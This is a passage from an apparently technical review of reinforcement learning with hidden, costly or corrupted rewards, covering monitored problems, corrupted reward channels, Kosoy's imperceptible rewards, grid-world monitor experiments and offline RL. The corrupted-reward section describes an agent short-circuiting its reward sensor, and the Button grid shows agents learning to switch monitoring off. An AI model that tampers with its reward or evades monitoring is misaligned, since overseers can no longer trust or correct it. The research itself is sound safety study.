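Bottleneck favors pessimistic algorithms, though, because the hidden reward in its ⊥ cells was −10, the lowest in the environment, which made the worst-case assumption correct. Had those cells held a high reward, the same policy would still have been minimax-optimal but would have missed it. Kazemipour and colleagues add in a footnote that Directed-E² would also converge in unsolvable problems if it started from pessimistic estimates, so part of its failure in Bottleneck comes from its starting values. The researchers tuned the new algorithm's constants by hand for each environment, and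 its reliance on counting visits restricts it to problems with a manageable number of states.

The guarantee has two drawbacks. First, an agent that has given up on a good option never learns of its mistake, because it can't get the evidence that would correct it, and more training only makes it avoid the option more consistently. Second, the agent starts to avoid an action whose reward is unobservable only after trying it often enough to conclude that no reward will appear. A household robot of this kind would spill water repeatedly before it began to treat unsupervised spills as bad.

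### When the observed reward may be false

All of this relies on the monitor being truthful. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the number the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, and it then observes the maximum reward, with no ⊥ to warn it.

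They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment and the true rewards from the start. Minimising worst-case regret can lead to a different choice from maximising worst-case return. In the spare-room example, where the room is worth between −10 and 30, the robot's regret can be as high as 30 + 1.47 = 31.47 if it stays out, but at most 10 − 1.47 = 8.53 if it goes in. A robot that minimises worst-case regret therefore goes in, while a minimax-optimal robot, which maximises worst-case return, stays out.

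Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. Over 100 steps, a policy that collects 60 in the original world collects 40 in the mirror world. If the best policy in the original world collects 90 and the worst collects 10, the best in the mirror world also collects 90, since 100 − 10 = 90. The policy that collects 60 then has a regret of 30 in the original world and 50 in the mirror world. Any other policy's two regrets also add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more, which is half the worst policy's regret of 80.

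The high reward the robot receives in the shower may be false, but it is just as possible that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is false.

Stronger assumptions alone don't remove the problem. Everitt and colleagues next suppose that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have high rewards. Even then, they construct cases where an ordinary agent does almost as badly as possible. With ten states open to corruption, its regret is 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does equally badly. After exploring every state it settles on one, but the same observations could come from a world where that state has the lowest true reward.

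#### Richer data

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it cannot check the reward observed in a corrupt state against another source. Everitt and colleagues study what changes if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. For example, two states might have observed rewards of 0 and 1, with at most one of the states corrupt. If the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If it observes both rewards from each state and gets 0 and 1 both times, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

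"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn all true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. With more than 2q reports, the correct ones outnumber the false ones. For example, a robot whose reward signal is corrupted in the shower could leave and ask someone in the kitchen what the true reward for showering is. Careful human evaluations in a laboratory and stories about how people live could both meet the condition. Watching a supervisor act often doesn't, because it tells the agent only about states within easy reach.

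The proof assumes that any error in the reported reward depends on the state the agent is in, not on the state whose reward it is asking about. A short circuit in the shower meets this assumption because it corrupts reports only while the agent is there. The assumption fails if a supervisor misjudges the reward for being in the shower no matter where the agent is when it asks.

#### Randomisation

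Where no cross-checks are available, Everitt and colleagues turn to quantilisation, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably land on a good one. Under the same favourable assumptions as before, the regret per step is at most

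1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

which is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt.

One experiment used a 25-cell grid with four good cells (reward 0.9 each) and one corrupt cell (observed reward 1, true reward 0). Over 100 runs, Q-learning averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. The quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, depending on the threshold, with standard deviations above 0.3 because an agent that draws the corrupt cell stays there.

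With only one good cell, the results ranged from 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 to 0.05 at 0.8, the theoretically recommended value. The choice of threshold shouldn't matter here, because each one admits the same two cells under the paper's definition. Everitt and colleagues report the gap but don't explain it, so the experiment supports the theorem less strongly than it appears to from the four-cell figures.

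### Rewards that only an experiment reveals

An agent can also care about something it never perceives as a reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa and never sees the person she saves. She receives no reward signal, although she could travel there and look.

Kosoy first shows that hiding the reward completely makes learning impossible even in a very easy problem. An agent moves between two states, worth 0 and 1, that look the same to it. It knows that one of its two actions always leads to the state worth 1 and the other to the state worth 0, but not which is which. The agent knows the reward function and can undo any mistake on the next step, yet it can never learn which action to take.

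Her remedy is to restrict what a reward may depend on. She defines an instrumental state as a complete set of predictions, which gives the probabilities of everything the agent would observe under every course of action. Two situations with the same predictions are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward of a 50–50 mixture of two states must also be the average of their rewards, because the agent can't distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between them. Finally, the reward function must be continuous, so that observations in the very distant future make little difference to it.

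Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The experiment may do damage. In her example, a machine pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the result, but this makes the tools inside move chaotically and ruins the work. So the machine has to look occasionally, learn how the levers behave, and keep the shutter closed most of the time.

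Her algorithm alternates between working and testing. The agent draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to how probable it currently considers each, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Then it runs the reward experiment, updates its probabilities and draws again. For γ close to 1, the average regret on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most

C · ∛[(τ + t) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ))]

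where C is a constant, t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, and D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. The symbol τ (tau) is the most that a bad starting state can cost in the long run. The part that depends on γ is about 0.36 at γ = 0.99 and 0.10 at γ = 0.9999, so a patient agent loses little, but the improvement is slow. If the agent perceives its rewards, the corresponding bound has a square root in place of the cube root and shrinks faster.

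The average is weighted by the designer's prior probabilities for the different environments, so the agent could still do worse than the bound in a particular environment, which a worst-case bound would rule out. The bound also covers only problems in which the agent sees the state itself but may not know what it means. Kosoy's example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight and can tell the metals apart, but doesn't know which is heavier. She reports no experiments with the algorithm.

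The bound also requires τ to be finite, which excludes traps, and the agent's own destruction is usually a trap. If the agent gets the same blank observation forever after its death, death is a single instrumental state with a single reward. A bodyguard robot that blocks a bullet would then get the same reward whether or not the person it was protecting survived. Kosoy suggests that an outside adviser who knows the traps could help, but leaves the proof to future work.

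### The assumptions compared

| Model | What the agent receives | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored problem (Kazemipour and colleagues) | The true reward or ⊥ | Truthful monitor, known lowest reward, countable visits | Nearly the best worst-case return on all but a finite number of steps |
| Corrupt rewards (Everitt and colleagues) | A number that may be false | A limit on corrupt states, plus either cross-checks or many good states | Regret per step falls to 0 with cross-checks and stays below a fixed limit with randomisation |
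| Instrumental rewards (Kosoy) | Observations but no reward | Reward depends on observable consequences, experiments of limited expected length, no traps | Average regret approaches 0 as γ approaches 1 |

These assumptions suit different problems. A soil probe stuck on "bone dry" breaks the truthfulness condition, and Monitored MBIE-EB handles this badly because one false +1 counts as an observed reward and ends the algorithm's pessimism about that action. Cross-checking would catch the fault if the robot could also learn the state of the soil from a camera in the next room. Kosoy's approach suits the puddle that dries before the owner comes home, because the reward depends on what the robot could have found out while the floor was wet, for instance by phoning.

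All three models assume that a true reward exists, so none covers cases like the sleeping cat, where nobody has decided on one. Asking the owner doesn't make Kosoy's theorem apply, because the theorem covers only experiments that estimate a reward already fixed when they begin.

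## Experiments with agents that learn in small worlds

The guarantees for monitored problems assume that the agent explores enough to see every observable reward. Whether it does depends partly on how the software treats ⊥, because that treatment changes what the agent learns as it explores. Researchers have studied this in simulated worlds of a few cells.

### Five treatments on one grid

Parisi and colleagues tested five treatments on a grid of three by three cells. The agent starts in the top-left corner and earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. Ordinary moves earn 0. The grid comes in three versions:

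- Simple: the agent can ask for monitoring on any step, at a cost of 0.2. If it doesn't ask, it receives ⊥.
- Penalty: the same, but some cells have a reward of −10.
- Button: the penalty cells remain, but a button in the bottom-right cell replaces the request. It switches monitoring on and off, and every step with monitoring on costs 0.2. Each episode starts with monitoring on or off at random.

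The best policy goes to the goal, avoids the penalty cells and doesn't use monitoring. In the Button grid, if monitoring is on at the start, the agent therefore has to switch it off on the way to the goal.

When the software filled in 0 for ⊥, the agent in the Simple grid asked for monitoring on the step into the goal, because it recorded 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for that step with monitoring and 0 without, although the unmonitored step would have earned 1. In the Penalty grid, entering a penalty cell counted as −10.2 with monitoring and 0 without, so the agent walked straight through penalty cells with monitoring off. In the Button grid, it crossed penalty cells to press the button and then went to the goal. Parisi and colleagues also tried other fixed values and got poor results.

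Skipping the update had the opposite effect, and the agent asked for monitoring in every cell. In the Button grid, it reached the goal when monitoring was on but moved at random when monitoring was off, because its estimates there were still at their equal starting values. Skipping the update also discards the monitoring cost, which the agent always observes.

Parisi and colleagues gave the agent two tables of value estimates, one for the environment's rewards and one for the monitor's. They first had the agent choose the action with the highest sum of the two estimates. The agent solved the Simple and Penalty grids this way, but in the Button grid it got stuck walking into the wall in the starting corner whenever monitoring was on.

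For example, suppose the agent can reach the goal in two moves to the right across penalty cells, or in six moves by a safe route that begins by going down. In the environment table, going down is worth about 0.95, and bumping into the wall first is worth 0.94 because it delays the safe route by only one step. The values in the monitor table depend only on the number of steps until monitoring costs stop, not on the penalties. They are −0.79 for going down and −0.59 for bumping into the wall and then taking the short route. Adding the two tables gives 0.16 for going down and 0.35 for the wall, so the wall scores higher. But each table's values are based on the agent following the best route according to that table afterwards, and the agent can't follow both routes.

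Parisi and colleagues then had the agent choose its action from the environment table first and use the monitor table only to decide whether to ask. This agent took the safe route in the Button grid but never switched monitoring off, because pressing the button was a pointless detour by the environment table's values.

A reward model was the only treatment that worked everywhere. For each cell and action, the software averaged the rewards it had observed and used that average whenever the reward was undefined (⊥).

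| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in 0 | Pays for monitoring at the goal | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored | Crosses penalty cells, presses the button |
| Skip the update | Always asks | Always asks | Moves at random with monitoring off |
| Two tables, highest sum | Best policy | Best policy | Gets stuck in the starting corner |
| Two tables, environment first | Best policy | Best policy | Leaves monitoring on |
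| Reward model | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

The three treatments that solved the Penalty grid all learn about the environment separately from the monitor, so they also apply a −10 reward seen with monitoring on when monitoring is off. Collecting data for the reward model still takes time, and an agent that always saw its rewards learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy. The difference grew with more complicated monitors.

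In a world this small, researchers can trace the mechanism behind each policy cell by cell, but the results don't show how often large systems fail in these ways. Parisi and colleagues designed the grids to expose differences between the treatments, and chose where to hide rewards and the penalty for seeing them.

### The corridor with two coins

A reward model can only learn from rewards that the agent observes. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues use their corridor to show how an optimistic agent can fail to observe the rewards that matter. The agent sees rewards only after pressing a button, which incurs a penalty. A small coin lies at the left end of the corridor and a large coin at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin, and collecting either coin ends the episode.

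Suppose the large coin is four moves away, γ is 0.9, and the agent starts with an optimistic estimate of 10 for each coin. Its choice then goes as follows:

1. The small coin is one move away, so going left looks worth 10. Going right looks worth 10 × 0.729 = 7.29, because the reward would come three steps later.
2. Pressing the button costs 1, which the agent can see. It makes either route look worse.
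3. The agent goes left without pressing the button, collects the small coin and receives ⊥.
4. Nothing contradicts the estimate of 10, so the next episode starts with the same comparison and the agent goes left again.

If the coins' rewards were visible, the agent would lower its estimate for the small coin and try the other end. Here it can correct the estimate only by pressing the button. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never press it, because the estimates include the penalty for pressing but not the value of what the agent would learn.

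Informative rewards elsewhere in the corridor don't solve the problem. Parisi and colleagues imagine a version in which every empty cell has a penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin. If the penalties on the way are −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, going right looks worth about 6.73 instead of 7.29. Going left still looks worth 10, because it ends the episode before any more penalties. Although the penalties shrink towards the large coin, they make the small one even more attractive to an agent that has the same estimate for both.

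Parisi and colleagues used the corridor as an illustration and didn't run it as an experiment. Their closest test was River Swim, in which the agent swims against a current and a button at the left end controls monitoring. In the one run they examine in detail, which lasted 40,000 steps, the optimistic agent hardly explored with monitoring on, and its final estimates were badly wrong.

### Heading for the least-tried action

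One method uses visit counts instead of value estimates to guide exploration. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, where states and actions include those of both the environment and the monitor. Its target is the least-tried state-action pair. It then calculates ln(t)/N, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the target's count. If the result is above a threshold (0.01 in the experiments), the agent heads for the target. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value estimate.

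The agent navigates by learning a separate value table for every possible target. Each table uses an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. The software generates this reward itself, so it's never missing. In the corridor, pressing the button and collecting the large coin with monitoring on are both rarely tried actions, so the agent will eventually try them, however bad they look in its estimates of the real reward.

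Since ln(t) grows slowly, the agent spends a smaller and smaller share of its time exploring. The proof that the agent converges to the best policy assumes that the monitor is truthful and sometimes shows every reward, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

They compared this method with five others on eight small worlds: pure optimism, random exploration, two kinds of bonus for rarely tried actions, and a method that plans ahead to reach such actions. They tested each world with all rewards visible and then with each of five monitors. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. To see rewards under the other four, the agent had to ask, press a button, pick the one available expert out of four, or carry out a sequence of penalized actions. Every agent used a reward model to replace undefined rewards (⊥) with estimates.

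When all rewards were visible and the world had no randomness, pure optimism worked best, as expected. Hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random made it fail. This can happen if the agent reaches the large coin, doesn't see its reward and fills in a prediction from a model that has no data yet. The prediction is close to 0, so the optimistic estimate drops before the agent has seen any evidence against it.

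Directed exploration was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of its 100 runs in every world and with every monitor. Its advantage was statistically significant everywhere except River Swim, where it did no worse than the alternatives. It also observed far more rewards. In an empty six-by-six grid where the agent had to ask to see rewards, it observed about 7,500 in 15,000 steps, as expected from an agent that tries asking and not asking equally often.

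The agents differed in their starting value estimates as well as in how they explored. The directed agent started with estimates of −10, while the others started with optimistic ones. To check whether this mattered, Parisi and colleagues gave four of the alternatives the same low starting values, and those four agents did even worse.

A more important limitation is that the scores leave out the rewards the agent received while learning, because they come from tests in which it followed its best estimates without exploring. After 40,000 steps, ln(t) is about 10.6, so the agent stops exploring only if it has tried every pair at least 1,060 times. In the detailed River Swim run, it had tried one pair just 374 times, so it was still exploring when training ended. One of the other worlds contains toxic clouds with a reward of −10, and an agent that tries to even out its visits has to enter them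 repeatedly. This is harmless in a simulation but could rule out the method for a real robot.

The method also needs a table for every target. River Swim with a button has six positions, two monitor states and two actions, so it needs 24 tables. A robot with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it couldn't keep the counts. Parisi and colleagues suggest replacing the tables with one neural network and the counts with approximations.

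### Paying to see a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) introduces problems in which the agent earns every reward but sees one only if it chooses to, which subtracts a fixed amount from its score. These deductions count from the first step, so finding the best policy can lower the score by more than the policy raises it. The paper's example is a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments, where having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation isn't worth the money, although the next patient still needs a treatment.

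Standard exploration methods fail here even without a corridor. Suppose an action is worth 0.8 and observing its reward subtracts 0.5, so that taking the action and observing the reward is worth 0.3. Q-learning estimates both values correctly and so learns not to observe. An optimistic agent adds a bonus to uncertain rewards but then plans as if it knew them, so it has no reason to observe them. An agent that draws one hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it has the same flaw. Kosoy's algorithm avoids this flaw by running separate reward experiments.

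Q-learning with a reward model found the best policy in Parisi and colleagues' Simple and Penalty grids, even though the agent lost reward when it asked for monitoring. It succeeded because the agent sometimes asked by chance while exploring, and an agent needs to see an action's reward only once if that reward never varies. Schulze and Evans expect Q-learning to fail where the agent must see the rewards of some actions many times.

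#### When to stop paying

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) first studies the question in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards and takes a penalty each time it observes a reward. The best strategy is to observe rewards for some number of rounds and then never again. If the agent doesn't observe the reward in one round, it knows just as much in the next but has fewer rounds left in which to use new information, so an observation that wasn't worth the penalty before can't become worth it later.

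Deducting reward for each observation also increases the loss from comparing nearly equal options. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent loses little by testing two such options, because the worse one is almost as good. When observations reduce its reward, the deduction is the same however close the options are. In the worst case, total regret over n rounds then grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of √n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million therefore multiplies regret by 100 instead of about 32.

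Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for deciding when to observe a reward at a cost. The agent estimates how many more observations it would take to change which option it ranks best, and multiplies that number by the cost of each. It observes the reward only if the total is less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the option it currently ranks best. For instance, eight observations at a cost of 2 each give a total of 16. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative but handled the change in cost better.

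In problems with several states, the agent also has to decide in which states observing the reward is worth the penalty. The opening position in chess occurs in every game, so learning a reward for it can't improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a ten-state world with a long path that forks only at the end, where only the last two states have rewards worth observing. Methods that separately estimated the value of knowing each reward did well there. In a ten-state chain with its reward at the end, the same methods observed rewards too often and did worse than ones that adjusted the number of observations as they went. When the penalty was large, never observing rewards did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's initial assumptions were somewhat optimistic. Krueger and colleagues caution that these tests are not a rigorous comparison.

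#### Planning to use the information

Schulze and Evans let the agent plan by simulating many possible futures, including some in which it gives up reward to make observations. They tested this on two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Each observation of the reward subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total. An agent that guesses averages 0.5 per round, and one that knows the better option averages 0.8. If three observations were enough to identify the better option, they would subtract 1.5, which the agent would recover in five rounds by earning 0.3 more per round than by guessing.

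Schulze and Evans started from an existing planner, BAMCP, which almost never paid when there were 30 rounds. Most of its simulated futures continued with actions that made no use of what the agent had just learned, so paying looked like a pure loss. Because it didn't pay, it also collected no real data to improve the simulations. They changed the planner so that the simulated agent learns during the simulation. With more than 15 rounds, this version, BAMCP++, mostly earned close to the best possible return minus three payments. With exactly 15 rounds, it still wrongly rated paying in the first round as worse than not paying, even after 100,000 simulations.

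BAMCP++ also did better on 25 random problems with five states, earning an average return of 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that pays for the first N tries of every action. However, the random problems came from the same probability distribution that BAMCP++ assumed in its planning. On forked paths like the one in Krueger and colleagues' test, BAMCP++ won with 30 episodes, but the simple rule won all four tests with 50. In the hardest of these, the simple rule earned 42.9 out of a possible 50, and BAMCP++ earned 32.9. Schulze and Evans see this result as an obstacle to using BAMCP++ on larger problems, because the number of possible futures had grown enormously while the number of simulations stayed the same.

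### Invalid actions in a simulated cyberattack

An agent can also choose an action that its world doesn't allow. CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulation of attacks on computer networks, originally crashed when an agent did this. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) added software that replaces an invalid action with a random valid one, so that standard algorithms could train in the simulation. They then had to decide what reward to give the agent for its invalid choice.

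They compared three answers using an attacker agent in a network of ten machines with no defender, although their project was mainly about training defenders. The agent's score was the reward it collected in an episode of up to 2,000 steps, mostly for breaking into more of the network.

- With a reward of −1 for every invalid action, the attacker scored 0.
- When it received whatever the random replacement earned, it scored 283.
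- With a reward of 0, whatever the replacement earned, it scored 359.

The penalised attacker kept to actions that were always valid, even though they earned nothing. It never used the "connect" command, which takes over another machine but is invalid for many combinations of machine, port and credentials. Kunz and colleagues describe the agent as paralysed by fear, but the average reward per attempt can explain its behaviour. Suppose one connect command in a hundred is valid and earns 10, while each invalid one earns −1 with the penalty and 0 without it. With the penalty, an untrained agent averages 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89 per attempt, which is worse than the 0 it gets from a useless action. Without the penalty it averages 0.1, so it has a reason to keep trying and can learn which combinations work.

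Giving the agent the reward for the replacement action avoids this trap but makes its data misleading. The agent gets credit for an action it didn't choose and can't tell which of its commands were valid.

The difference between 283 and 359 is uncertain because Kunz and colleagues give a single score for each treatment, without a margin of error. In their later training, which always used a reward of 0 for invalid actions, an attacker trained with the same algorithm scored 320.6 in the undefended network, with a 95% confidence interval of ±34.1. That is about halfway between the two scores, so some of the gap may be chance. The scores also may not be fully comparable. If Kunz and colleagues tested each attacker under the rule it was trained with, the 283 includes rewards from random replacements and the 359 doesn't. Neither problem could explain the score of 0, since an agent that never connects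 to another machine can't spread through the network.

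## Training on fixed data with missing or wrong rewards

The agents in the small worlds could press a button or ask an expert to see a hidden reward. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't check a reward that is missing or wrong. It gets a file of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and has to learn a policy without acting itself. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning and use it where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare.

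### Why the algorithms are pessimistic

Ordinary Q-learning can learn a bad policy from fixed data even if every reward is correct. Suppose the recordings show a robot watering plants on a balcony, but never show it driving towards the edge. A neural network still estimates a value for that action, perhaps 5, while the recorded actions are worth about 1. The "max" term in the update selects the 5, which then raises the estimates for earlier states. The agent can't try the action during training to correct the error, so the trained robot drives off the balcony.

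Offline algorithms therefore treat whatever the data doesn't cover as bad. Some keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Others subtract a penalty from the value of rarely recorded actions, or rule those actions out. Offline algorithms assume the worst about both the reward for an unrecorded action and where it leads, whereas Monitored MBIE-EB assumes the worst only about rewards it has never observed.

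### Three kinds of wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline algorithms on recorded data in which they had changed only the rewards. They tried three replacements: zero on every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

One test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The true reward is 1 for each step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Reversing the sign of this reward penalises both staying up and moving forward. An agent that could experiment would probably learn to fall over at once to end the episode.

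The offline agents did not behave this way. Their training data came from a half-trained hopper that scored 44.3 on a scale where random movement scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The ATAC algorithm scored 84.8 when it learned from the true rewards, 94.0 with zeros, 92.3 with random numbers and 91.5 with reversed rewards. Behaviour cloning, which only copies the recorded actions, scored 53.3. Agents trained on wrong rewards also stayed up longer. They averaged more than 997 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the agent trained on the true reward and 457 in the recordings.

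Li and colleagues then repeated the test on a large scale with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from a desired return and has no explicit pessimism. The data came from 15 D4RL datasets, five for each of three simulated robots, and 15 Meta-World tasks for a robot arm. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those they used to choose settings. Each final score is an average over ten random seeds with 50 episodes each.

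The table lists ATAC's scores on eight of the D4RL datasets. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained robot, and "medium-replay" recordings come from the many policies a robot went through in training.

| Recordings | Score in the data | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
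| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

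Wrong rewards did no harm on two of the hopper datasets and made almost no difference on the expert one. They clearly did harm on the medium-replay data and on most of the half-cheetah data.

### Staying within the data

Li and colleagues explain both the successes and the failures by showing that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

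Here π is the policy and r̃ is the reward recorded in the dataset, whether right or wrong. V_r̃(π) is the policy's expected return under that reward. The cost c(s, a) is 0 if the data covers action a in state s, and 1 if it doesn't. V_c(π) adds up these costs in the same way that a return adds up rewards. Since costs are never negative, the constraint holds only if the policy never leaves the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct. The constraint follows from the algorithm's pessimism and doesn't have to be programmed in.

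The proof starts from the guarantee that, with pessimism, the algorithm's policy does nearly as well as any policy the data covers. This holds for every reward function that matches the recorded rewards and gives all other steps at least some floor value. One such function gives every step outside the data the floor value, say −100. If recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, every policy that stays in the data has a return of at least −10. A policy that leaves on the first step with probability p has a return of at most 10 − 101p, so it is worse than any policy that stays if p is above about 20%. With a floor of −1,000 the limit drops to about 2%, so more pessimism means a smaller chance of leaving.

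The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, illustrates both parts of the constrained problem. Its medium-expert data combines recordings of a half-trained runner and an expert. The reversed reward favours running slowly over running fast, and running backwards most of all. But both runners had learned to run forwards, so running backwards would take the agent outside the data. ATAC scored 41.0, close to the half-trained runner's 40.7. The constraint kept the agent to recorded ways of running, and the reversed reward made it choose the slower one.

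### Positive data bias

Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data is suitable. Li and colleagues define this property, positive data bias, for a whole class of possible wrong rewards. Data is 1/ε-positively biased if

V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

for every reward r̃ in the class and every policy π that solves the constrained problem to within an error of δ. V_r is the return under the true reward, π* is the best policy, and O(δ) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. In words, an agent that stays in the data and maximises any reward in the class loses at most about ε of the true return. If ε is 0, the bias is infinite and the reward in the file doesn't matter.

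Data recorded from a perfect expert has infinite bias for any reward, because the only way to stay in the data is to do what the expert did. This fits ATAC's nearly identical scores on the hopper's expert recordings. A recording process that cuts bad attempts short also creates bias.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the true reward is −1 for touching lava and +1 for touching a key. Each recorded attempt ended as soon as the agent touched the lava, or otherwise when time ran out. An agent that has reached the key can stay there forever. They trained a simple pessimistic algorithm, PEVI, with zero, random and reversed rewards. It learned the same policy each time and reached the key. Behaviour cloning failed because it copied the bad attempts along with the good ones.

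A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the agent plans 20 steps ahead, recordings last at most 10 steps, and the algorithm assigns a reward of −1 to each step without data. In one recording the agent touches the lava on step 3, in another it wanders until time runs out, and in a third it reaches the key on step 8. The third recording has no missing steps because the agent can stay at the key. The random rewards average 0.5.

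| Recording | Missing steps | Total, zero reward | Total, random reward | Total, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the lava | 17 | −17 | −15.5 | −16 |
| Wanders until time is up | 10 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| Reaches the key | 0 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

The key is best in every column. Even with the reversed reward, the +1 for touching the lava doesn't make up for the 17 missing steps. The length of the recordings contains the information missing from the rewards.

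The hopper's recordings have the same structure because they end when the robot falls. In the medium dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length, so an agent that avoids running out of data also avoids falling. The agent has to look ahead to do this. Behaviour cloning also picks recorded actions, including some that led to a fall a few steps later.

Together, the survival instinct and positive bias guarantee that the policy's true return falls short of the best by at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data is positively biased. The guarantee assumes that the data covers everything the best policy would do, which may not be true of recordings of a half-trained hopper.

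They also propose measuring the bias by dividing the best possible return by the difference between that return and the lowest return an algorithm achieves with the three wrong rewards. For ATAC's scores, taking 100 as the best possible, this gives about 12 for the hopper's medium data, 1.9 for its medium-replay data and 1.7 for the half-cheetah's medium-expert data. Computing the measure requires knowing the true reward and training the agents.

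#### Tasks with a goal

In the Meta-World tasks, a robot arm has to do things such as press a button or open a door. Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts per task, ten by a working script and 100 by the same script with random disturbances. They tested the trained agents on 50 new goal positions. On a task that required inserting a peg, behaviour cloning succeeded in 58% of attempts, while ATAC succeeded in 82% with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with reversed rewards. On a drawer-opening task, however, ATAC succeeded in 72% of attempts with the true reward and 35% with zero rewards, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 88%.

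The peg result is striking because failed attempts last the full 500 steps, and so collect more random or reversed reward than successful ones. Pessimism outweighs this because the data don't show what follows a failed attempt, while the software treats a reached goal as a state that lasts forever. But Li and colleagues added this treatment of the goal themselves. In the original software, every attempt lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, and they note that such data generally has no positive bias. Whether a wrong reward does harm can therefore depend on a small choice in preparing the data.

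### Data without a helpful bias

All half-cheetah recordings last exactly 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information about quality. On the medium data, ATAC with wrong rewards scored between 41.4 and 43.1, about the same as copying, so the survival instinct amounts to imitation here. With the true reward, ATAC reached 51.2.

The problem with medium-replay data is instead that it contains many ways to keep hopping, some much better than others, and only the reward distinguishes between them. On the hopper's medium-replay data, PSPI scored 101.4 with the true reward but between 31.0 and 46.9 with the wrong rewards. Researchers generally want offline data to be as varied as possible, because variety raises the score an agent can reach with a correct reward. Li and colleagues point out that variety also makes the agent more dependent on that reward, and can do harm if no good reward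 is available.

They caution that data bias can also conflict with the user's intention, and then even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. If every recording of the plant-watering robot shows it flooding the plants, a pessimistic agent will flood them too, because the data contains no moderate watering. They make the same point about social prejudice in data, such as gender or racial bias. A designer can't easily correct it by changing the rewards, because the agent is insensitive to them.

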